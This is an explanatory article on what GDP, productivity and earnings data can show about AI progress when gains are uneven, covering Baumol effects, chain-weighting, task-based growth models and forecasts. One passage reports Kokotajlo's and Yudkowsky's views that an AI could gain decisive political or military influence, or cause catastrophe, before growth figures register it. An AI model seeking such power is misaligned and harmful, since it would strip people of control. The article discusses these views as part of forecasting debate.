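# What GDP, productivity and earnings data can show about AI progress when gains are uneven across sectors

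## What GDP, productivity and earnings measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year or a quarter. Productivity is output per hour of work, or per unit of labour and capital combined. Earnings are the profits of companies and the pay of workers. Economists developed these measures to track slumps and living standards, but forecasters, investors and technology executives now also use them to track artificial intelligence (AI). They reason that a technology able to do much of the work people do should make the economy produce far more. That reasoning seems right but incomplete, because some of the rules statisticians use to calculate GDP matter a great deal when one kind of work speeds up enormously and related work doesn't.

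### How statisticians add up an economy

The modern US national accounts descend from the economist Simon Kuznets's estimates of national income for 1929 to 1932, which gave the government its first comprehensive measure of the Depression's effect on output. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US figures, describes three ways to calculate GDP: adding up spending on final products, the incomes that production generates, or the value that each industry adds (BEA 2026). The totals should agree, since whatever one party spends another receives. In practice, the spending and income totals differ a little because they rest on different data, and the agency publishes the gap as a "statistical discrepancy".

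GDP counts final goods and services. Statisticians don't separately count intermediate inputs, which producers buy and use up in making something else, because the price of the finished product already includes their cost. Krugman and Wells, in their economics textbook, define a producer's value added as its sales minus its purchases of intermediate goods and services. Summing value added over all producers gives the same total as summing final sales.

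This example uses invented figures for one year in a chain of four American businesses. A chip maker sells $100 million of processors to a cloud company, which rents out computing power. An AI firm pays the cloud company $60 million to run the AI firm's models. The AI firm charges a hospital $90 million for software that drafts clinical notes and reads scans. The hospital bills patients and insurers $500 million for treatment.

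| Producer | Sales ($m) | Intermediate inputs ($m) | Value added ($m) | Final product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | 100 | 0 | 100 | Yes, investment |
| Cloud company | 60 | 0 | 60 | No |
| AI firm | 90 | 60 | 30 | No |
| Hospital | 500 | 90 | 410 | Yes, consumption |
| Total | 750 | 150 | 600 | |

Sales come to $750 million and GDP to $600 million. The processors count as final goods because they last for several years. Buying them is an investment, so their cost is not deducted from the cloud company's value added. GDP is called "gross" because it does not subtract the wear on equipment. The $90 million that the hospital pays for AI does not appear in final spending. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, see this as a general difficulty, since much of AI's promise lies in its use by firms, and statistical agencies do not collect data on which AI services firms buy.

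Suppose that before it bought the software, the hospital did the same work with its own staff and billed the same $500 million. Its value added was $500 million then and is $410 million now. The other $90 million has moved to the AI firm and the cloud company, and the total for health care hasn't changed. For the software to raise GDP, the hospital has to treat more patients, the staff it no longer needs have to produce something elsewhere, or statisticians have to conclude that the treatment got better.

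If the chip maker is in Taiwan instead, the cloud company's $100 million still counts as investment. But GDP covers only domestic production, so statisticians subtract the $100 million of imports, and the purchase adds nothing to GDP. GDP is now $500 million. A country that buys many foreign chips can therefore report very high investment with a much smaller effect on GDP.

Investment also includes assets without physical form. In past revisions, BEA began counting spending on software and on research and development as investment, so an AI firm's spending to build a lasting model can enter GDP as the creation of an asset. The 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts, the international rulebook, also lists AI as a separate type of software. Because the accounts are based on transactions, they record no household purchase when people use a free service, however much they value it. Coyle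 and Poquiz cite May 2025 figures of about 15.5 million paying subscribers to OpenAI's standard service, compared with some 400 million weekly users.

### From dollars to quantities

Nominal GDP values output at current prices, and real GDP removes the effect of price changes. If a hospital bills $500 million this year and $525 million next year, but its prices rise by 5 percent, its real output, the amount of care it provides, is unchanged. Headlines about "growth" nearly always refer to real GDP.

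Statisticians convert nominal spending to real output by dividing it by a price index, called the deflator. They do this category by category (the US accounts split consumer spending into more than 350) and then combine the results. An error in a deflator therefore causes an error in measured real output. If the index for hospital care overstates inflation by two percentage points a year, measured real hospital output grows about two points too slowly, even though every dollar figure is correct.

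Quality adjustment accounts for changes in a product's quality. Suppose the chip maker again sells $100 million of processors at the same price each, but each is now worth twice as much to a buyer as last year's. Statisticians treat that as a halving of the price, so real investment doubles while nominal investment stays the same. The "hedonic" version of the method uses market data to estimate how much buyers pay for each characteristic, such as speed or memory. It works best for products whose characteristics can be listed and measured. AI services are harder to adjust for because, as Coyle and Poquiz note, they can improve a lot through use, feedback and further training while the price stays the same, and conventional deflators tend to assume a stable product.

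Chain-weighting combines the growth of products as different as processors and hip operations into one rate. US statisticians compare each year only with the year before. They value both years' quantities at the earlier year's prices and again at the later year's, take the geometric mean of the two growth rates, and multiply the annual results together into a chain. Using one fixed year's prices throughout would badly distort growth when relative prices change a lot, because computers valued at the prices of decades ago would dominate the total. With chain-weighting, each product contributes roughly its share of spending times its own growth, so a category with 1 percent of spending that grows by 50 percent adds about half a point to GDP growth. A product that gets much cheaper may lose its share of spending, which is the basis of the case against using chain-weighted GDP to gauge a technology.

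### Productivity and earnings

Labour productivity is real output per hour worked. Its growth rate is approximately output growth minus growth in hours, so if output grows 3 percent and hours grow 1 percent, productivity grows about 2 percent. The headline US figure, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), covers "nonfarm business", which excludes government and nonprofit institutions. Many American hospitals are nonprofits, so the figure leaves out any effect AI has on productivity inside those hospitals.

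Labour productivity is output per hour worked, so it can rise for reasons that have little to do with technology. Economists interviewed for Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) attributed part of that year's strong productivity growth to weak hiring and a slow-growing labour force, which held down total hours while output kept growing. One of them, Nicole Cervi of Wells Fargo, thought the lack of job changes might be holding productivity back, since people who switch jobs often find work that suits them better.

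Total factor productivity (TFP) is real output per unit of labour and capital combined. Suppose again that output grows 3 percent and hours 1 percent, and that the stock of machines, buildings and software grows 4 percent. If labour receives 60 percent of income and capital 40 percent, combined inputs grow by 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 percent, which leaves 0.8 percent for TFP. Labour productivity grew by 2 percent, but 1.2 points of that came from giving each worker more equipment. The distinction matters for AI because companies are adding equipment on a huge scale. TFP is a residual, so it includes the effects of better technology and management as well as any errors in measuring the other terms.

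"Earnings" can mean corporate earnings, which are the revenue and profits of companies, or worker earnings, which are wages and salaries. Wages and profits both come out of value added. The hospital's $410 million goes partly to nurses and doctors and partly to the owners and lenders. Both kinds of earnings are sums of money rather than quantities, and a listed company's reported earnings also include what it makes abroad, which GDP excludes. The two kinds don't have to move together. In 2026, US wages were failing to keep up with inflation while productivity grew well, and Cervi told Marketplace that workers did not seem to be the ones benefiting.

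### Growth as a yardstick for AI

A test score shows what an AI system does under test conditions, and people can dispute whether the test matters. Output growth is appealing because it doesn't depend on test conditions or on agreement about which tests matter. Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used it to define transformative AI, meaning software with as much impact on the world as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she made this precise as a tenfold acceleration in growth, with the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of about every twenty-five. Annual growth would rise from a little under 3 percent to around 30 percent. Cotra liked the definition because it avoids arguments over whether the AI is one program or many, or whether it has feelings, but she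 granted that this makes it less concrete.

Cotra's written definition, quoted in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020), assumes that people use the software "everywhere that it would be economically profitable" to do so. The definition therefore concerns what the software could do to growth. A system could meet it even if hospitals took fifteen years to adopt the system, and GDP might look ordinary for much of that time.

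Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used economic growth to define the speed of AI "takeoff", which the research group AI Impacts describes as AI's passage from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he called takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. Even a slow takeoff would include four years of growth averaging about 19 percent a year, while doubling in one year takes 100 percent growth.

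Christiano expected a slow AI takeoff. He argued that a worse version of something is usually easier to build, and that a worse version of very powerful AI would have almost as big an impact, so the economy should be growing extremely fast before the most powerful systems exist. He conceded that nuclear weapons did not follow this pattern. The best counterargument he knew was the gap between chimpanzees and humans. On this analogy, the worse version of AI would be of little use, like a chimp, and one further step would have an enormous effect. He thought the analogy was weak because evolution wasn't selecting chimps for usefulness in science or industry, while AI developers do aim at usefulness.

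Business leaders also use economic growth to judge AI progress. GeekWire's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella has a formula to gauge the long-term success* (2025) reports Nadella's view that artificial general intelligence will have arrived when, for example, the developed world is growing at 10 percent. He suggested that this may have been the peak rate of the Industrial Revolution, but it is well above the rate at least for the world as a whole, which grew about 1 percent a year after 1850 by Cotra's figures.

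Some people who expect very powerful AI reject GDP as a yardstick altogether. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks such AI would probably kill everyone, responded to Christiano's test by saying he mainly expects that "growth stays at 5%/year" until a sudden end. Kokotajlo makes a more modest argument that doesn't require an instant catastrophe. He argues that raising world output takes years, because it means designing products, building factories and displacing established firms, but an AI might gain decisive political or military influence sooner. His precedent is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output had barely departed from its old trend. If he is right, GDP growth could accelerate too late to serve as a warning, even if GDP were measured perfectly.

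The measurement problem is separate, and by late 2026 it has become pressing. AI systems now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved famous theorems that had been open for decades. BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that US labour productivity grew 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, reports that GDP grew at an annual pace of 3.4 percent in that quarter and that investment in information processing equipment rose 37.4 percent. Even in that good quarter, GDP grew at less than a fifth of the pace needed to double it in four years.

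AI's effects on the economy as a whole may still be small, because coding and mathematics are a modest part of it and most firms work much as they did before. Or the effects may be larger, and the statistics may be poor at detecting them. Economists had a similar argument about computers in the 1980s, known as the Solow paradox. Coyle and Poquiz give considerable weight to the measurement explanation. They write that if anyone had kept tables of industrial inputs and outputs when steam power spread, the tables would have shown more steam engines and more cotton, but not the factory system that connected the two.

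Both explanations can be true at once, and a low growth figure alone cannot distinguish them. It is evidence that AI's effects are small only to the extent that large effects would have raised it. High figures need the same care, since a surge in domestic chip production or a fall in hours worked could raise productivity even in a year when hospitals treated nobody better or faster.

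## How a fast-improving sector loses weight in total output

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol explained how an economy can grow slowly even when some of its industries improve quickly. His best-known example of work that doesn't become more productive was the string quartet. Four musicians need as long to play a piece now as they did when it was written, while factory workers produce more each year. Concert promoters still have to pay musicians enough to keep them from taking other jobs, so live music becomes more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep wanting both, a growing share of spending and workers goes to the industries that improve slowly. Economists call this the Baumol effect, or cost disease.

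Coey (2025) gives a simpler version with code in place of factory goods. An economy makes only houses and code, using only labour, and people want the two in fixed proportions. Programmers become more productive every year, but builders never do. At the start, half the workers build and half write code. As coding speeds up, the economy needs fewer programmers for each house, so workers move into building until nearly everyone is a builder. Total output can at most double, because the whole workforce can build only twice as many houses as half of it could. Growth therefore falls towards zero, even though programmers' productivity keeps rising without limit.

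GDP statistics would show the same loss of weight, because chain-weighting counts each sector's growth in proportion to its share of spending. In Coey's economy the quantity of code keeps rising, but its price falls faster, so spending on code shrinks towards zero and its growth counts for less and less.

### The share formula

People rarely want goods in fixed proportions. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how readily they switch between goods when relative prices change. If code becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to houses, people buy about σ percent more code per house. Code's share of spending falls when σ is below one, because the extra quantity doesn't make up for the lower price, and rises when σ is above one.

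Suppose a sector has a share s of total spending, and its productivity rises A-fold while nothing else improves. Suppose also that firms compete, so that the price falls in line with cost, and that workers and equipment can move freely between sectors. Total output is then multiplied by

[s·A^(σ−1) + 1 − s]^(1/(σ−1))

and the sector's new share of spending is

s·A^(σ−1) / [s·A^(σ−1) + 1 − s].

Before the improvement, the bracket equals s + (1 − s) = 1. The improvement changes only the first term, shrinking it if σ is below 1 and enlarging it if σ is above 1. The outer exponent converts the change in the bracket into a change in output. The exponent is undefined at σ = 1, but as σ approaches 1, the multiplier approaches A^s and the share does not change.

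If a sector with 10 percent of spending becomes ten times as productive every year and σ = 0.5, then A^(σ−1) in the first year is 10^(−0.5), or 0.316. The weighted sum across sectors is 0.1 × 0.316 + 0.9 = 0.932, and raising it to the power 1/(σ−1), or −2, gives 1.152. Output therefore grows about 15 percent in the first year, while the sector's share of spending falls to 0.0316 / 0.932, or 3.4 percent. The second year starts from that smaller share, so the same tenfold gain raises output by less.

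| Year | Growth, σ = 0.5 | Share after | Growth, σ = 1 | Share after | Growth, σ = 2 | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 3.4% | 26% | 10% | 90% | 53% |
| 2 | 5% | 1.1% | 26% | 10% | 474% | 92% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 0.35% | 26% | 10% | 826% | 99% |

After three years the sector is a thousand times as productive. With σ = 0.5, total output is 23 percent higher, and no further improvement in that sector could ever lift the gain above 23.5 percent. With σ = 2, output is about a hundred times higher, and the sector has become practically the whole economy. Someone who saw only the growth figures for σ = 0.5 would probably conclude that the technology was running out of steam, although it improved tenfold in each of the three years. (Official chain-weighted GDP tracks the formula closely when relative prices change modestly and only loosely when a price falls by 90 percent in a year.)

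Coey argues that stagnant growth wouldn't justify doubts that AI will transform the economy, since growth can stagnate precisely because some things have become so abundant. That is right about growth rates, but how much richer people end up depends heavily on σ. In the economy of houses and code, they end up with twice as much of everything, which is a large gain but hardly a transformation. If σ were 0.9 instead of zero, output would rise about a thousandfold before growth faded. Growth approaches zero in both cases, so a low rate late in the process is little evidence of how much has changed. The level of GDP would show the difference, provided people's spending patterns don't shift merely because they are richer and statisticians account for quality and new goods correctly.

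### The claim about infinite software

When σ is below one, output stays finite even if A is infinite. The sector's term disappears from the formula, and output is multiplied by 1/(1 − s) raised to the power 1/(1 − σ). Charles Jones (2026), a growth economist at Stanford, used a limit of this kind in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk at a Stanford reunion. He said that software is 2 percent of GDP, "so we'd be just 2% richer with infinite software".

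Jones's reason is that when every task is needed, the slowest-improving ones, which economists call weak links, limit total output. The standard example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings failed in the cold, regardless of how good its other parts were. His own example is the iPhone, which needs design, manufacturing, marketing, shops and customer service. It would lose much of its value if Apple did any one of these badly. Unlimited software would help with every step but would not change the factories or shops.

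With s = 2 percent, the formula gives a gain of 2.0 percent as σ nears zero, 2.6 percent at σ = 0.2 and 4.1 percent at σ = 0.5. Jones's figure is therefore the lowest that the formula allows. He reaches it with a slightly different formula, which he and Christopher Tonetti, also of Stanford, set out in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). It raises 1/(1 − s) to the power σ/(1 − σ) instead, which gives 2 percent at σ = 0.5 and only 0.7 percent at σ = 0.25. The two versions differ because Jones and Tonetti hold the output of every other task fixed, so the programmers and computers that used to produce software produce nothing afterwards. In the share formula, they move to other work, which multiplies output by a further 1/(1 − s).

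For software this hardly matters, because moving 2 percent of the economy's inputs elsewhere would add little. It matters a great deal for the larger case that Jones and Tonetti take up next, in which AI does all cognitive work, a third of GDP, with infinite productivity. With σ = 0.3, GDP rises by only about 18 percent. If the displaced people moved to the remaining work and did it as well as those already there, the gain would be about 78 percent. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a summary by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article on the subject, reports a similar calculation in which AI replaces cognitive labour making up half of all inputs, and GDP rises 19 percent. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives that figure at σ = 0.2. Moving the displaced half into other work would more than double GDP.

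So the small numbers apply to an economy in which accountants, lawyers and programmers stop working and don't move to other jobs. This may be realistic for the first few years, since an accountant needs time to retrain as an electrician, but the numbers seem much too low for the long run.

The claim about software also depends on σ being well below one (at σ = 0.9 the gain would be 22 percent) and on a narrow definition of software. The 2 percent covers what software does now. People who expect AI to matter usually expect it to take over work that is not software today, which would make the relevant s much larger.

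### Hulten's rule and two forecasts from one formula

Forecasts for the next decade usually use a simpler calculation, Hulten's rule, which the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978. In an efficient economy, a small productivity improvement in one industry raises economy-wide TFP by the improvement multiplied by the industry's sales as a share of GDP. In the previous section's invented economy, the AI firm sold $90 million of software and GDP was $600 million. If the firm gets 10 percent more out of the same staff and rented computing, it produces $9 million more, and GDP rises by 1.5 percent. The rule uses the firm's sales (15 percent of GDP) rather than its value added (5 percent) because the firm gets more out of the computing it buys as well as its own workers.

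The rule treats spending shares as fixed, which is reasonable for a small improvement but amounts to assuming σ = 1 for a large one. For the sector in the table, it would predict that total output grows 26 percent every year and doubles in three years, compared with an actual gain of 23 percent if σ is 0.5.

In 2024, Daron Acemoglu published one forecast of AI's effect on productivity over ten years, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel published another. Both applied the rule to tasks and multiplied four numbers. The MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, compares the numbers they chose.

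| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that firms can profitably automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving on each | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of value added, adjusted for exposure to AI | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Nobody disputes the formula, but Aghion and Bunel's inputs are higher in every row, by factors of about 3, 2.2, 1.5 and 1.07, which multiply to a tenfold difference in the result. Nearly half of the disagreement, on a logarithmic scale, is over how many tasks AI can affect. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) summarises Acemoglu's case for low inputs, which is that firms can profitably automate only a limited share of tasks, and that most of the evidence on savings comes from tasks that are easy for AI, while work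 that depends heavily on context will be slower to automate. Acemoglu chose his numbers before AI agents could finish a day's software work, so they now look low for programming, though perhaps not for nursing or construction.

The calculator also includes three scenarios that Anton Korinek, Jones and colleagues published in 2026, with cumulative gains by 2030 of 0.7, 3.1 and 13.4 percent. In the most extreme scenario, AI affects half of all tasks, is used 60 percent of the times people perform them, and cuts unit costs by more than half when it is used.

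These forecasts differ in how easily GDP data could contradict them. Acemoglu's predicted gain of 0.07 percentage points a year is far too small to detect, because growth varies by more than that for other reasons. Flat productivity growth until 2034 would fit both his forecast and AI having no effect. Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points a year would probably be detectable over a decade but could easily be missed over two years. The extreme scenario adds about 2.1 points a year, which would nearly triple US private-business TFP growth from its average of about 1.2 percent a year since 1950. A few years of ordinary growth would be enough to rule out that scenario on its stated timetable.

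### Automation as more tasks move to machines

All these calculations take as given the set of tasks that AI can do. Jones and Tonetti's full model lets the set grow. They write total output as

Y = Z·[∫ αᵢ·Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) di]^(σ/(σ−1)), with Yᵢ = kᵢ·Kᵢ + lᵢ·Lᵢ.

Yᵢ is the output of task i, αᵢ is its importance, and Z is all other productivity. Kᵢ and Lᵢ are the capital and labour that firms assign to the task, and kᵢ and lᵢ are how productive each is at it. Within a task, a machine can fully replace a person. Between tasks, the elasticity of substitution σ is below one (Jones and Tonetti use 0.3), so every task is essential. Even if the output of every task but one were unlimited, the remaining task would still limit total output.

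A firm hands a task to machines once machines become the cheaper way of doing it. If machines improve smoothly, the firm switches at the moment when the costs are equal, which means that the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines go on improving faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti express this as

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement).

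The baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks plus the growth rate of Z. For US private business from 1950 to 2023, the estimated baseline is about −0.1 percent a year. Capital's share averaged 35 percent, and machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Adding 0.35 × 3.6 to the baseline gives about 1.2 percent a year, which matches actual growth in total factor productivity (TFP).

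The Baumol effect lowers capital's share, because the tasks machines already do get cheaper as the machines improve. Capital's share has held up only because new tasks have moved to machines. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if no more tasks had moved to machines after 1950, capital's share would have fallen almost to zero, and at least 87 percent of the TFP growth since then would not have happened. On this account, AI that gets much better at work computers already do would barely change total growth, while AI that takes over a new kind of work would add to it, slowly at first.

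The calculation needs a figure for how fast tasks have moved to machines, which no statistical agency collects. Jones and Tonetti therefore asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 or 150 essential tasks for each industry and judge what fraction of each task machines were doing at ten-year intervals. The answers imply that machines did a third of private-business tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, with about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks automated each year. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti warned that these estimates were the key "weak link" in their results. The March version shows that if the true rate of automation is half of what ChatGPT reported, the estimated advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and automation's contribution to past growth nearly vanishes. The conclusion that σ is low is better supported. A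 survey of many studies puts the elasticity between capital and labour as a whole at around 0.3, other recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that σ must be lower than these. They also cite the shrinking share of income that goes to computers as evidence that σ is low.

They then ran the model forward, with extra output funding research, research improving machines, and better machines taking over more tasks, including research tasks. In the January version, output was 4 percent above its old trend by 2040 and 19 percent above it by 2060. In the March version, which treats the 2060 figure as the result of AI continuing historical patterns, output is 13 percent above trend by 2060, and growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. The three points they label on the March path were 3, 13 and 35 percent above trend, and in Jones's slides of May 2026 they were 4,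 15 and 38 percent above. Changing the assumption about machines has a much larger effect than these revisions.

The March version also contains a second simulation, in which machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, or reaches 13 percent by 2040 in a later version. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. The simulation starts from growth of 4.2 percent a year, about double the latest annual rise in US labour productivity, so the whole economy is not yet behaving like the computer industry.

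In the slow simulation, whether growth eventually explodes turns on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ, which measures how strongly extra output leads, through research and automation, to still more output. If Φ is below one, growth settles at a steady rate, and if it is above one, growth accelerates without limit. A rough version is

Φ ≈ [human improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)] / growth of total output.

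Φ is almost exactly one if people improve by 0.5 percent a year, the automation rate is 1.7 percent, σ = 0.3 and output grows by 3 percent. Φ rises to about two with the computer industry's automation rate of about 4 percent, and falls to 0.57 if the 1.7 percent rate is halved. The projected future therefore depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimate.

Jones and Tonetti tried three endings to the slow simulation. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If people always keep a few percent of tasks, growth falls back to the rate at which people improve. If the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, growth keeps rising. The three paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years, so even perfect growth figures from that period could not show whether an economy was heading for explosion or stagnation.

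A steady growth rate could also conceal a large contribution from AI. US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and a hundred-million-fold increase in the number of transistors on a desk. In the essay version of his talk, Jones takes seriously the possibility that AI will raise growth, but his slides also consider a more pessimistic reading, that each of these inventions kept growth from falling. If so, AI could be doing as much for growth as electricity did while the rate stayed at 2 percent.

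### Whether the bottlenecks will last

Critics of this argument mostly accept the arithmetic but doubt that the slow tasks will stay slow. Coey's 2025 essay points out that as a bottleneck becomes more expensive, people can earn more by finding substitutes for it. This has happened with Baumol's quartet. Recordings and broadcasts now supply most of the music people hear, and Baumol conceded in 1967 that the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance.

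Jones and Tonetti allow for some of this by treating a new method as another way of doing an old task, as when farmers replaced an ox and plough with a tractor steered by GPS. In those terms a recording automates the task of providing music, and σ need not change. Their account of how ideas arise is more open to criticism. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that in their model a single stock of ideas improves every task according to a fixed pattern, whereas real firms would aim their research at the tasks holding them back. He also objects that the model has no separate place for AI that improves AI, or for digital workers whose numbers grow with investment, and that parameters fitted to the past forty years or more may not hold once AI is helping with the research. He admits that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build. Until somebody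 builds them, his objections indicate the probable direction of error in the estimates but not its size.

*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), by Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Jones speak, attributes its disagreement with Jones and Tonetti to different expectations about robots. Jones and Tonetti name some work that people will probably keep for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outdo people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires, and expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, because AI software now learns generally enough for robots and the remaining obstacles are ordinary hardware engineering.

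The benchmarks Bayesian Investor cites show that AI has improved very quickly at cognitive tasks, but the forecast's extension to physical work rests mainly on research demonstrations of dexterous robots. Bayesian Investor also claims that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. That seems too strong, because something else would then be scarce (Bayesian Investor suggests energy, and Conversable Economist mentions land and natural resources), and σ would determine how much that scarcity held back the rest of the economy. Growth might still be far higher than it is now, since people can build power stations faster than they can raise and train workers.

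The share formula shows why the last tasks to be automated matter so much. With σ = 0.5 and inputs free to move, making 10 percent of the economy infinitely productive multiplies output by 1.23. Doing the same for 50 percent multiplies it by 4, for 90 percent by 100, and for 99 percent by 10,000. The tasks that machines can't yet do hold back growth for a long time, and growth then speeds up quickly once few of them remain. The speed at which tasks move to machines therefore matters more than how good the machines are at any one task.

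*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how fast improvement can lead to still faster improvement. Research in one sector makes research in others more productive, so better software speeds up work on chips, which in turn speeds up work on software. Higher output also pays for more research. But new ideas tend to get harder to find, which slows progress. Growth becomes explosive if the two feedback loops together outweigh this effect, and the paper derives the exact condition. In a simple simulation fitted to recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and only 5 percent of tasks in other sectors produces a singularity, meaning growth that accelerates without limit, within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

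The simulation is much more aggressive than either of Jones and Tonetti's, and its starting condition, full automation, is demanding. If AI did most of the work of software research but people still chose the questions or checked the results, there would be a weak link in the sector that is supposed to drive everything else. The six years are also counted from full automation, so Davidson and colleagues would expect ordinary GDP growth before that point, and such growth is very little evidence against their simulation.

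## Why real GDP can miss a technological leap

The share formula in the previous section gives a single answer for how much total output grows when a sector leaps ahead. Statisticians can't use it because they observe prices and quantities but not the elasticity σ. They have to choose which prices to use to value the quantities, and when relative prices change a lot, different choices give very different growth rates.

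### One economy, three growth rates

In a hypothetical economy, people spend $100 on computing and $900 on everything else. Some years later they spend the same amounts but get a thousand times as much computing and 20 percent more of everything else. Nominal GDP is $1,000 in both years.

| Prices used | Calculation | Growth in real output |
|---|---|---|
| Old year's | (100 × 1,000 + 900 × 1.2) / 1,000 | 101-fold |
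| New year's | 1,000 / (100/1,000 + 900/1.2) | 1.33-fold |
| Chained | 1,000^0.1 × 1.2^0.9 | 2.35-fold |

At the old prices, the new year's computing is worth $100,000, which is almost all of the value of that year's output. At the new prices, the old year's computing is worth ten cents and its other goods $750. Both valuations are correct. Someone in the old year would have needed about $101,000 to buy what people now get for $1,000, and someone now could buy the old year's entire output for about $750.

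Computing accounts for a tenth of spending throughout, so the thousandfold rise in computing multiplies chained real GDP by 1,000^0.1, or about 2.0. Doubling the output of every good and service would have the same effect.

The figure of 2.35 assumes that statisticians link many very short steps. The US method links annual steps, so it would give 2.44 if the change took ten years at a steady pace, and 11.6 (the geometric mean of 101 and 1.33) if it all happened in one year. A sudden leap in an existing product can therefore raise official GDP by more than the same leap spread over a decade. This doesn't apply to products that didn't exist the year before, since they have no earlier price or quantity to compare with.

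### Wentworth's argument and the reply

In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2021) notes that US real GDP had grown about sixfold since 1960. Yet he had a laptop, an internet connection and a smartphone full of road maps, and he thought any one of these would have cost at least a hundred times an average annual income in 1960, if anyone could have made it at all. He attributes the discrepancy to the use of recent prices. He estimates that the price of a transistor has fallen roughly a trillionfold since 1960, so at recent prices all the transistors of 1960 are worth almost nothing, and the growth in their number adds almost nothing to real GDP. Goods that are still expensive, such as housing, dominate the calculation. He concludes that real GDP growth "mostly tracks production of goods which aren't revolutionized".

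He drew a lesson about AI. Some people argue that because real GDP has grown smoothly through several technological revolutions, AI progress will probably be smooth too. Wentworth replied that GDP would look smooth even after a massive jump in AI, because the calculation would give most weight to whatever AI had left unchanged. (His example was paintings by the old masters, which doesn't quite work, since GDP counts only new production. Live concerts would do.)

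The second row of the table uses chaining, as the official US figures have since 1996. Wentworth acknowledged this and said he had tried chaining and found much the same result. The invented economy suggests he was only partly right. If computing had improved by 20 percent like everything else, output would have grown 1.2-fold instead of 2.35-fold. Over thirty years, that is 0.6 percent a year instead of 2.9 percent, a gap that would be easy to notice.

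Computing matters that much only because it keeps its tenth of spending. If its share had fallen steadily from 10 percent to 1 percent over the same period, chained output would have risen 1.74-fold. The share falls when σ is below one, so Wentworth's description fits the later years of a technology better than the early ones. He acknowledges that under chaining, dramatic growth in one sector produces good GDP growth for a few years, before the price has fallen too far.

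He also thought real GDP might be a good gauge of how widely progress has spread. Builders gained balloon framing, standard lumber, plywood and indoor plumbing between the 1830s and the 1960s, but most new American houses are still built with methods from the second half of the twentieth century. If progress has narrowed to information technology, we would expect slower GDP growth. The chained calculation supports this view, since doubling output in a tenth of the economy raises total output by only about 7 percent.

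Commenters under the post defended the low weight on cheap goods. Prices are the right weights, one of them argued, because a price measures what one more unit is worth to the buyer. Suppose well-being u depends on the quantities c₁, c₂ and so on. A small change in the quantities alters well-being by

Δu = Σ uₖ·Δcₖ,

where uₖ is the value of one more unit of good k. Shoppers adjust their purchases until the ratios of these values match the ratios of prices. Dividing by the value of an extra dollar therefore turns the right-hand side into Σ pₖ·Δcₖ, which is the change in real GDP. One more transistor is worth very little today, so it should count for very little.

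Valuing today's phones at 1960 prices goes wrong for the same reason. A rich businessman in 1960 might have paid the price of a hundred houses for one smartphone, but buying one for every adult at that price would have cost many times the country's total wealth. Unlike the early buyers, most later ones would have had no urgent use for a phone.

Wentworth added an update accepting that output at 1960 prices is no better a measure of value than output at recent prices, but he still thought it the right figure for how strange the present would look to someone from 1960. The commenter granted that the price weights are right only for small changes. Because prices show how people trade one good against another and not how happy they are, adding up sixty years of those changes gives total well-being only under special assumptions.

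What remains of Wentworth's claim is also open to doubt.

The economist Philip Trammell, a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, imagines someone turning the oceans into orange juice. Output measured at base-year prices would rise enormously, but the change would make the world strange without making it rich.

### When growth and prosperity come apart

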